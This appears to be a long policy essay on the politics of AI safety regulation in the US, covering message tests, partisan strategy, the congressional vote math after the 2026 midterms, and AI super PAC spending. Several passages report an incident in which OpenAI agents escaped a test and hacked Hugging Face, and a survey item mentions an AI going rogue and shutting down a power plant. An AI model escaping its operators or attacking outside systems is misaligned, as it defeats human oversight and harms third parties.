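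Both parties also support protecting children from chatbots, but that is little evidence that they agree on frontier safety. In April 2026 Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz proposed the CHATBOT Act, which would make companies offer family accounts so that parents can control how their children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). Cruz had tried to block most state AI laws less than a year earlier. The two positions are consistent, because parental controls cost a developer little and don't affect what it trains.

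### What the coalitions agree on

The members of these coalitions mostly agree that AI companies should not be free to do as they like, but they agree much less about who should stop them. Populist conservatives want power to stay with states and families, while many Democrats would give it to a federal agency. This disagreement matters little when both sides only need to vote no, as they did in July 2025, but a great deal when they have to decide whether the Commerce Department may block a model and whether California may keep its own law.

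A letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026 better shows who supports frontier rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations warned of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and asked for mandatory independent audits and binding federal standards that leave stronger state laws in place. The signers include the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader. Most of the others are AI safety organizations or consumer and good-government groups that usually work with Democrats. None of the signers is comparable to the 17 Republican governors who defended the states' right to regulate.

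## Which ways of describing AI risk appeal to both parties?

In message tests from 2025 and 2026, Americans found warnings about jobs and children more compelling than warnings about human extinction, and Trump voters also responded to warnings about weapons. Most of these tests come from groups with a stake in the results, and few measured whether a message changed anyone's mind. The newest test suggests that conservatives take the larger danger more seriously when they hear about something an AI system has already done.

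### Jobs, children or extinction?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in detail against leading with extinction. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilize the public over AI. The team wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times.

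Descriptions of AI risk that focused on jobs ranked first, and those that focused on children ranked second. Weapons did modestly well, mainly because of Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk had the lowest average score.

This method forces people to choose, which stops them from calling everything important. But a forced ranking always puts something last. Suppose that 60 percent of people would sign a petition after reading the best message and 58 percent after reading the worst. If most people slightly preferred the first message, the second would still get a low score. The test had no control group and gave people nothing to sign, so it can't show that any message moved people to act.

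The abstract also overstates the result by saying that existential risk did worst in every demographic group. In the results section, it ranks last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Wording also mattered a lot. A single message about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme, and one clumsy sentence about extinction could have done the same to the existential risk theme. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. The design supports the modest claim that Americans preferred these messages about jobs and children to these about extinction.

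A British trial used a stronger design. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong essay by a technology founder, describes the trial, which the Social Change Lab, a group that studies social movements, ran in March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the index, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Since the top theme scored exactly 100, these are probably relative scores, not percentages of readers who would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

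Messages about jobs did best in the American test but only moderately well in the British one. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the American test had no environmental theme and measured what people found compelling rather than what they were willing to do. Messages about extinction did badly in both. The British trial can't show how Republicans would react, though Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request, also included plans for an American study.

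The extinction argument may be more persuasive when the speaker has more time. According to the LessWrong essay, the three-person staff of ControlAI, a British campaign group, used it to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures. A legislator in a private meeting can ask questions, unlike someone reading a sentence on a screen.

The problem with the jobs theme is that one party can easily claim it. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines experiments on more than 1,000 videos, which the firm scored by how much they raised support for Democrats. Populist videos about AI did better than those on other topics. The sample script promises people displaced by AI a guaranteed job, health care and housing, paid for by corporations and billionaires.

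Many Trump voters share the worry behind that script. In the firm's March 2026 survey, 50 percent of them wanted the government to prioritize displaced workers over incentives for technology companies, and 24 percent wanted the opposite. Among Harris voters, the figures were 67 and 15 percent. But a message designed to elect Democrats is unlikely to win over Republican politicians, even if their voters agree with half of it.

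### Present harms first, then a real incident

The research firm Engagious looked for a message that would appeal to both conservatives and liberals. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show which sentences they like. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, in late July and mid-August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

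The message that worked with all four groups starts with problems people already recognize, such as lost jobs, data centers and harm to children. It then describes an emerging problem, using the case of OpenAI's agents escaping a test and hacking the company Hugging Face. It raises catastrophic risks only after these, including people using AI to cause mass harm or control others, and AI threatening humans by itself. It ends with six measures, including government testing, incident reports, a "kill switch" and tighter export controls on chips.

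The first version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, on the theory that people would believe those who build the technology. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The full extent of the Hugging Face hack became known between the two rounds, so Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of it. Most participants hadn't heard of the hack. Many were horrified, and risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real to them.

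The hack probably made the difference, but the test can't prove it because the second script also changed other things. It acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. The published summary doesn't name the client or give group sizes. It also doesn't report a test of the same facts in another order, so they might have worked just as well in reverse.

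In the first round, participants supported all six measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe, which may be a more useful result than the sequence. Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but grudgingly accepted specific rules. These findings suggest that advocates can win support for a kill switch without first persuading people that AI could cause extinction.

Conservatives also worried more than liberals about China. Some of the men in the focus group feared that American rules would leave China unrestrained, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Most Republicans in the Fox News poll chose the opposite, although a few men in a focus group are much weaker evidence than a national survey.

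The American ranking and the British trial both came before the Hugging Face hack. Now that an AI system has actually escaped its operators, that theme might rank higher in a new test.

### The same review in different words

Small changes in wording can reverse which party likes a policy more. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from volunteer online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Several questions were about government review of advanced models before release. The table's figures come from the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the full list of questions and answers.

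| How the question presented the review | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for national security risks, which the government already runs with companies | 56% | 65% |
| A formal safety review that White House officials are considering | 64% | 66% |
| Required review, against voluntary review | 70% | 62% |
| A focus on safety review, against a focus on AI opportunity | 74% | 62% |
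| A review like the one for new drugs, against light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% |

Republicans were 9 points more supportive than Democrats in the first row and 12 points less supportive in the last. With about 350 people from each party, either gap alone could be mostly chance, but the 21-point swing between them is too large for that. The policies aren't identical, though. Republican support hardly changes from row to row, so nearly all of the swing comes from Democrats.

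National security is the obvious explanation, but some Democrats may have been reacting to Trump, since the first two questions describe things his administration was doing or considering. An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly varying whether the question mentions the administration.

Support for a ban depends even more on the alternative offered. In one survey, when voters had to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, 63 percent chose the ban, including 56 percent of Republicans. When the choice was between the same ban and mandatory safety standards, only 21 percent of voters and 18 percent of Republicans chose the ban. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore both cite accurate figures from the survey.

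### Arguing from the audience's own values

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy from values the audience already holds, even if the speaker cares about it for other reasons. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who did the best-known experiments, found in 2013 that most environmental messages appealed to care and preventing harm, values that liberals tend to stress. When they gave people a message about pollution contaminating land, water and human bodies, conservatives became roughly as supportive of environmental protection as liberals.

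In 2015 they tested the method on other issues, with both conservatives and liberals. Conservatives were more supportive of same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans. Liberals were more supportive of military spending after reading that the armed forces help poor people escape disadvantage. Without prompting, most people who were asked to persuade the other side argued from their own values instead.

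Well-known findings about persuasion don't always replicate. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel and colleagues (2026) reported five replication studies of three highly cited ways of talking about climate change, with 3,216 people in all. They found only limited evidence that these messages persuade. Moral reframing could fail in the same way when advocates apply it to AI, so they would still need to test messages about frontier models, even though a message about gay marriage worked in 2015.

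The AI evidence so far loosely fits the theory. Trump voters respond to messages about weapons, and conservatives in the dial tests worried about China. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) offers a third hint. It surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes preemption, and showed voters statements from well-known people without naming the speakers.

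Sixty percent of respondents agreed with Pope Leo that AI builders should cultivate moral discernment and a reverence for life, and 44 percent agreed with Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man, his liberty and his worth". Three optimistic statements drew less agreement. Thirty-eight percent agreed with Sam Altman's statement on scientific progress, and 35 percent agreed with David Sacks's on cutting red tape. Thirty-two percent agreed with Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, while 31 percent disagreed.

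This ranking is less informative than it looks because the statements differ in how strong their claims are, as well as in the values they appeal to. Hardly anyone objects to moral discernment, while Andreessen's statement calls AI possibly the best thing civilization has ever created.

People apparently respond as strongly to severe harms as to everyday ones, such as harm to a child, when a question describes a specific event. The same survey also asked whether AI companies should face major penalties in various cases. Seventy percent said yes if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70 percent if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69 percent if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support tended to be higher in the five Republican-leaning states that the survey covered in depth than in the nation as a whole.

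Toscano and Stone also ran a randomized experiment. They told each respondent about a local candidate from one party who held one position on AI, and asked whether this made the respondent more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make companies liable for harm to children. In the 17 states where Trump did best, Republican candidates lost support if they backed preemption, even among Republican-aligned voters. Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, although, as the researchers concede, people are bad at predicting their own votes.

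### Who says it

That survey hid the speakers' names, so it tested only the messages. To test the effect of the speaker, a survey could randomly attribute the same warning to different people, such as a Republican official, the head of an AI laboratory, a scientist or a bishop. The party-cue experiments suggest that the speaker would matter, especially to people who know little about the policy.

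The dial tests are weak evidence that laboratory heads persuade liberals more than conservatives, because participants heard about three of them together, in a script that also differed from the later one in other ways. In an online experiment on AI's effects on the environment, it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. Neither is a partisan figure, so that result is little evidence about how much difference Hawley or the Pope would make as a messenger.

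### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

AI ethics critics have long argued that predictions of doom distract people from harms such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this between February and June 2024. The experiments included 10,800 people recruited online, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

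Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risk, another about present harms and the third about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in content but not in tone.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. The second experiment came closest to showing that the headlines distracted people from present harms, as ratings of how serious those harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this fall. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential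 ones.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply from the existential-risk side, welcomes the finding but objects to Hoes calling the subject "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. Her wording at least suggests she wasn't trying to help the advocates.

The experiments measured what individuals worry about after reading a few headlines. The critics' complaint is also about institutions, since a government office or a foundation can't study everything on a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this point and leaves the question of funding and regulatory attention open. The published results also aren't broken down by party, so an effect on Republicans alone could have gone unnoticed.

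A campaigner who mentions both extinction and deepfakes in a speech probably won't make the audience care less about deepfakes.

### When opponents answer

Most of these tests showed people only one side of an argument. In real politics the other side replies, and experiments on competing messages have found that replies change how people respond. In 2004 Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported that a single framing could push people away from their usual principles, but that people who heard both sides mostly stuck to them. If Republicans generally distrust federal agencies, a message about AI may move them in a survey but lose much of its effect once an opponent mentions bureaucracy.

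The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the report on the June survey, says most policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection. Many included an objection, but some of the most striking results came from questions that didn't. Between 82 and 86 percent agreed with three statements about keeping AI under human control that had no counterarguments. The question on which 78 percent preferred mandatory standards to no regulation didn't mention that standards might slow innovation or help China. Support ranged from 55 to 71 percent on the eight questions that gave supporters' and critics' arguments before asking for an opinion.

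These policies differ, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of a counterargument. According to the report, each half of the sample saw a different version of some questions. Comparing those versions would give a cleaner measure, but the list of questions and answers doesn't show any such split.

The lowest figure, 55 percent, was for shared international safety standards, and the question included a warning that China might keep developing AI without restrictions. Republicans supported the standards by 49 percent to 33. Measuring how much the warning reduces support would require a randomized comparison of the question with and without it.

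Engagious tested an opposing script that promised longer lives, abundant food and AI tutors for children, and participants didn't believe much of it. But opponents of AI safety rules have stronger arguments than these, including that big AI companies would shape the rules to their own advantage and that regulation would help China get ahead. A test of the strongest opposing case would use a script written by the opponents themselves.

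Agreeing with a message in a survey also doesn't mean that people will act on it. For example, the pessimistic speech that Battiston and colleagues tested made people more supportive of government action but no more willing to sign a petition.

The sponsors' hopes can also influence the summaries. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible" and says the widest gap in its survey was 11 points, on export controls. But its own figures show that 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans preferred a temporary ban to no regulation, a gap of 17 points. The survey still found majorities in both parties for most safety measures.

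### Is it honest to lead with jobs?

Advocates disagree about whether people who mainly fear a catastrophe should campaign on AI's effects on jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues think they should, because anger about present harms creates demand for rules that also guard against worse ones. Public alarm about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help if a model turned out to be dangerous in some other way.

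*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a British precedent for concern about a narrow harm leading to broader regulation. After the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, her father's campaign contributed to the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the content she saw and which ministers have kept extending. The essay describes the step from narrow harms to rules for frontier AI as its least proven claim.

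The campaign could also stop at the first step. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that politicians might settle for age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without affecting frontier training. The CHATBOT Act, with its family accounts, is roughly this kind of measure. People who join over electricity bills may likewise leave once someone else pays for the electricity.

PauseAI, a campaign group, is building a movement openly around existential risk. It argues that the public must be organized before a crisis creates a chance to change policy. Its largest march, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while the LessWrong essay describes a petition against one Pennsylvania data center that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. A small movement with clear goals might still achieve more for frontier safety than a large one that wants less noise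 from data centers.

Supporters of the indirect approach often cite climate campaigners as an example. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the campaigners with making a global problem tangible by connecting it to traffic pollution. That may well have helped build the climate movement, but it didn't keep Republicans in it.

An advocate who believes that chatbots harm children can honestly say so and leave extinction for later. But if she cares little about chatbots and wants the law only as a step toward controls on frontier training, she is hiding something her listeners would want to know. Hiding it is also risky, because a leaked strategy memo about using children as an opening would confirm critics' suspicions of covert influence.

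The sequence from the dial tests avoids most of this difficulty, because the speaker gets to catastrophic risk in the same speech. Similarly, PauseAI UK organized the London march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, and the two groups took part in equal numbers, each under its own name.

The remedy advocates propose probably matters more than how they open their case. A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents would have applied to the Hugging Face hack and would also apply to a worse escape later. An advocate can therefore defend it to a worried parent and to someone who fears extinction for the same reasons. A local ban on data centers would do little to address either person's concerns.

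## Should advocates stay nonpartisan or take a side?

Advocates who agree on a policy and how to describe it can still disagree about which politicians to work with. The question became pressing on 3 November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress while Donald Trump kept the power to veto their bills. Advocates can stay out of party politics, support allies in each party separately, side with the Democrats, or get loud partisans on both sides to make AI a bigger issue.

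### Staying out of party politics

The case for strict nonpartisanship is that taking a side could make opposition to safety rules part of one party's identity. Each rule would then last only until that party next won. Because a catastrophe could come in any year, rules that hold only while the other party governs would offer little protection.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones distinguish two ways governments handle an issue. Usually a small circle of officials, experts and interest groups manages it and makes minor adjustments. Occasionally the issue enters general politics, where the parties fight over it and policy can change sharply in either direction. American gun control was mostly a matter of crime prevention until 1977, when activists took over the National Rifle Association's annual meeting and turned a hunting and marksmanship club toward defending the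 right to bear arms. Some states now let people carry guns without a permit, while others let courts take guns from people they judge dangerous. Protection of the ozone layer stayed out of party politics, helped by clear evidence of damage and industry cooperation on the solution.

A strictly nonpartisan group would give both parties the same briefings and offer conservative and liberal reporters equally early access to its research. It would stay on neutral terms with AI ethics critics, whose concerns many Republicans regard as left-wing. It might also run a confidential database of incidents at AI companies, like the one American pilots use to report near misses.

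Staying nonpartisan was easier in 2023. AI has since come up in Senate campaigns and the president's social media posts, and advocates can't make it a matter for experts again by keeping quiet about parties. But the government's testing centre remained after the change of president in 2025 partly because its work looked technical, and the same approach could protect other institutions.

### Allies in each party

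Public First, the network that Anthropic helps fund, has one election committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. The best argument for this arrangement is that people trust their own side. A Republican can tell other Republicans that AI threatens families or gives Big Tech too much power, while a Democrat can talk about workers. Neither has to endorse the other's views on other issues.

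In an April 2026 essay, Leicht argues that when rival networks put millions into the same few districts, each extra dollar achieves less and a complicated subject shrinks to a choice between for and against. Compromise then has to wait until one side wins outright, which is usually a bad time to write technical rules. He would spend the money on moderates instead. Donors would work out what a moderate should say in a 2028 primary debate after a rival calls for a pause. They would also help pass a law in 2027, with outside oversight and help for workers, that moderates could defend in that debate. The essay is addressed mainly to accelerationists, but he thinks safety advocates also have a role.

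The Democratic primary that Alex Bores lost illustrates his point. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that Public First and its industry rival, Leading the Future, spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores alone. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. More than 40 percent of the two networks' primary spending therefore went to a race between two candidates who both wanted safety rules.

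### Siding with the Democrats

Democrats in Congress are more willing than Republicans to regulate AI, and from January they will decide which bills get a hearing. Advocates with a firm place in a party's coalition can also expect attention from that party when it next holds the presidency, whereas neutral groups have to ask for a meeting.

Laws that one party passes alone can last. Democrats needed all 60 members of their Senate coalition to advance the Affordable Care Act in 2009, as Stevenson (2026) recalls in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, and the law survived Trump's attempt to repeal it in his first term. Opponents have to get another law through Congress to undo one, whereas Trump could cancel Biden's AI order with a signature.

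But a party and its allies don't always want the same thing. Philip Wallach, a scholar of Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Stevenson that he expects Democrats to pass some popular proposals knowing that Trump will veto them, to show voters what they would do after 2028. A vetoed AI bill could help Democrats win an election, but it wouldn't restrain AI companies in the meantime.

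An alliance might also tie frontier safety to data centers. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rates every member of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) in five areas of AI policy. The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but far apart on data centers (3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats). The NOTUS database found a much larger division, but it gave each member a single label, and many of those labels could have been based largely on views about data centers. If the scorecard is right, advocates who join a Democratic campaign against the AI industry would tie a fairly bipartisan concern to the most partisan area of AI policy.

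### Partisan voices on both sides

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (30 November 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that advocates worry too much about partisan allies. He thinks that embracing a popular issue makes a politician look better without making the issue look worse. In his view, Trump may be the only person who can bring about a pause in frontier AI development, and he is likely to act only if AI becomes a much more prominent issue. Many of the people with the largest audiences are partisans, so Lovely says advocates should recruit them on both the right and the left.

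Lovely offers several examples. Trump retreated on tariffs and on the "Minneapolis occupation", Lovely's term for the deployment of federal immigration agents there, after fierce partisan criticism of both. Republican attacks on Joe Biden over the border didn't make him want a looser policy. When Senator Bernie Sanders publicly opposed Flock's license-plate cameras, many right-wing users who dislike him posted that he was right.

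The first two examples are weak evidence because Lovely picked cases in which Trump backed down. Suppose a president has 20 unpopular policies, the other party attacks all of them, and he retreats on two. Anyone who studies only those two will find partisan criticism before every retreat and miss the 18 times it failed. Lovely's list omits the war in Iran, for example. Trump partly conceded that the war may have cost Republicans the midterms but said he would do it again (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The list also omits background checks for gun buyers. In 2013, about nine in ten Americans and a Democratic president supported them, but the bill got only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed.

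Other pressures contributed to the retreats. Trump paused most of his new tariffs in April 2025 after stock and bond prices fell sharply, so investors were pushing him the same way as his critics. On AI, investors would probably push the other way, and Lovely himself expects it to be extremely hard to get Trump to do something he thinks will hurt the stock market. Before the retreat in Minneapolis, federal agents had killed two people, and some Republicans had objected too.

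The border example shows only that Biden didn't react against his critics. Voters sometimes do, and Democrats became more favourable to immigration while Trump was attacking it in his first term. The posts about Flock are also weak evidence, because someone who came to like the cameras after hearing that Sanders disliked them would have had little reason to post about it.

A narrower version of the argument holds up better, which is that politicians respond when an issue is popular, prominent and likely to lose them votes. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that by August 2026, candidates in both parties were distancing themselves from data centers their own leaders had courted. Blaze Media's *Big Tech’s AI boom hits voters hard*, a column in a conservative outlet, complained that Republicans were staying quiet while Democrats outmaneuvered them. Democratic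 attacks thus made at least one conservative want the Republican Party to compete for the issue rather than defend data centers. It is less certain that the same would happen with frontier models, because nobody has to live next to them.

### The votes a federal law needs before 2029

A bill needs a simple majority in each chamber, but 60 of the 100 senators must usually vote to end debate first, a step called cloture. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

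Democrats will have 56 senators, including two independents who caucus with them. Commander reports that by 4 December they had won 260 House seats and Republicans 173. The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs between a Democrat and a Republican on 12 December (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). These counts are based on news organizations' calls, and some states have until mid-December to certify their results (America 2.0, *120th Congress*, 2026). Minnesota was due to certify its closest House race, which had a 317-vote margin after a recount, on 8 December.

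The table is based on every Democrat voting in favour. An override in the House would take 30 Republican votes, or 28 if Democrats won both runoffs.

| Route | Republican senators needed | Republican representatives needed | Trump's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law that Trump accepts | 4 | 0 | Needed |
| Ordinary law over Trump's veto | 11 | 28 to 30 | Not needed |
| Budget bill, limited to taxes and spending | 0 | 0 | Needed |
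| Resolution cancelling a recent agency rule | 0 | 0 | Needed |
| Hearings, subpoenas and votes against nominees | 0 | 0 | Not needed |

With Trump's consent, a bill therefore needs seven fewer Republican senators and about 30 fewer representatives, which is a good reason for Lovely to concentrate on him. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, expects a frontier AI bill to pass in the first months of 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

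An AI safety bill could realistically get four Republican votes for cloture. John Thune, Ted Cruz, Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have all sponsored, prepared or negotiated some kind of frontier safety bill, and all four will still be in the Senate. But they haven't agreed on the same bill, and Cruz wanted limits on state laws in return for federal rules. For every Democratic vote lost over those limits, the bill would need another Republican vote.

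Winning over eleven Republican senators may not be much harder than winning over four. Sarah Binder, who studies gridlock at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that a bill written to win four Republicans might have to move so far from the Democrats' starting position that a dozen or more would support it. Few senators sit between the parties, so there may be no version that attracts exactly four. If she is right, a bill that could reach a vote would be nearly the same as one that could survive a veto, and much milder than what Sanders wants.

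Absences also make an override easier. Cloture takes 60 votes no matter how many senators show up, but an override needs two-thirds of those voting. If six Republican senators stayed away, 63 votes would be enough and Democrats would need only seven Republicans. Some Republicans might prefer missing a vote to defying Trump on the record.

Congress overrode Trump once in his first term, after he vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, partly because it left social media companies' legal protections in place. The Senate vote was 81 to 13. A modest AI safety provision in a defence bill that Republicans already want probably has the best chance of surviving a veto. Overriding a veto of a separate AI bill would be much harder, and Casey Burgat of George Washington University told Stevenson that he sees little room for bipartisan legislation of any kind now.

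### How the AI super PACs did in 2026

Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. Of that, $27.9 million came from the tech right and $44.4 million from safety advocates and left-wing populists, so the industry's opponents outspent it. Stan cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats.

The table covers the general-election candidates Gage names. It leaves out Leading the Future's wins, which were all in safe seats except one in Florida.

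| Network | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed 3 Republicans in competitive races | All lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Backed 3 Republicans for the Senate | All lost |
| Public First | Backed 4 Democrats | All won |
| Public First | Backed 5 Republicans | 1 won |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed 6 Republicans | All lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed 4 Republicans and 1 Democrat | All lost |

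Leading the Future's most expensive loss was in South Carolina, where its committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two frontier safety bills, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, its only successful Republican. Gage counts Alliance for a Better Future as an ally of the tech right, which is odd because the group's adviser compares AI to a runaway train and its candidate in Michigan, Mike Rogers, had called for a slowdown.

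Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, the two populist groups, want to make AI money a liability for any candidate who takes it. Between them, they targeted ten people, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. Their combined record shows 11 losses because both groups count Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.

2026 was a very bad year for Republican candidates. Curran (2026), in *Democrats Secure Largest House Majority of 21st Century*, put the Democrats' gain at 44 House seats with four races still uncalled. The groups also chose Republican opponents who looked beatable. If each of the nine had an 80 percent chance of losing whatever anyone said about AI, there was about a 13 percent chance that all nine would lose. If each had a 90 percent chance of losing, that probability was 39 percent.

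Candidates' party predicted who won better than their backers' position on AI regulation did. Gage names 11 Republicans and five Democrats whom the networks backed. Ten of the Republicans lost, whether their donors wanted more regulation or less, and all five Democrats won. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future, which favors light regulation, backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, but his victory is not good evidence that voters wanted light regulation.

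The most interesting exception is Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed and who lost in a Democratic year. The national wave can't explain his loss, but local factors might.

Newsweek found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose were AI boosters, but boosters are common in the party. The NOTUS database classified nearly 70 percent of Republicans as positive about AI. If the same share are boosters, a random group of 15 Republicans would include at least 13 boosters about one time in eight.

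A PAC can also raise its success rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future imitated. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

A fairer test would compare the swing against Republicans these groups targeted with the swing against similar Republicans they left alone. Without that comparison, the results are poor evidence that attacking AI money works or that supporting Republicans fails. But they show that a large budget could not protect industry-friendly candidates in a bad year, which should make Leading the Future less frightening to legislators. Stan reports that Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

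### Did people vote on AI?

In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. That seems to conflict with a post-election survey by Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, in which AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

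A voter can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important, so Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) goes too far in saying that a majority called data centers a "top issue". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) more carefully describes them as a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important one. The networks usually share one exit poll, so the NBC and CBS figures are probably not independent.

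CBS found that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). However, Climate Power, which published the poll, campaigns on the issue.

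This is a problem for any strategy that relies on salience. Republican politicians can disappoint their voters on AI without losing them as long as those voters care more about something else. The electoral threat has to come from a primary challenger or from the few voters who would switch parties. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A politician who acted against them would therefore have little to fear from the public.

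### Practical costs

Advocates often worry that donors who support one party will become unacceptable to the other. Lovely replies that groups rarely refuse money from someone who also funds the other side, since companies give to both parties all the time. He says donors who are famous partisans, such as George Soros or Charles Koch, may be an exception. The AI safety donor Dustin Moskovitz is less well known, but conservative groups already point to his donations to Democrats. Even if a Republican group gladly took his money, its opponents would keep bringing him up in debates.

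Donors can distance themselves somewhat from campaigns by restricting how their money is used. Anthropic has given $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, by Gage's figures, and Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections. Such a gift can still help campaigns indirectly, because a nonprofit that no longer has to raise money for its other work can ask its remaining donors to pay for campaigns.

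Staff are harder to balance. One of Tomorrow Together's leaders, Rob Flaherty, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. That doesn't hurt a group that attacks Republicans, but a Republican senator would be unlikely to ask him for advice on a bill. A group whose employees nearly all vote the same way may also misjudge what the other party would accept, and hiring one conservative doesn't fix this very well. Former members of Congress from both parties lead Public First. Separate organizations for each party can go further, because neither has to explain the other's views.

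Access to the administration matters most to groups that need officials' cooperation. A group that advises on how to test models could lose most of its influence if officials stopped talking to it, but a group that buys television advertisements would lose little. Trump's appointees will run the government's model tests and any talks with China until January 2029, and he may not distinguish between an advocate who criticized his AI policy and one who campaigned against his party. Direct access can influence policy, as when technology leaders reportedly persuaded Trump by phone to postpone his May 2026 order.

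A new president can undo a predecessor's executive order even if the advocates who supported it were nonpartisan and had good access to officials. This was true of Biden's reporting rule and is also true of Trump's voluntary reviews.

### Which strategy, and when?

Strict nonpartisanship suits organizations whose work governments of either party have to trust, such as model evaluators and groups that maintain incident databases. It also works better for technical questions that few voters follow. It is a poor way to pass a measure that powerful donors oppose, because legislators can usually ignore a neutral expert without consequence.

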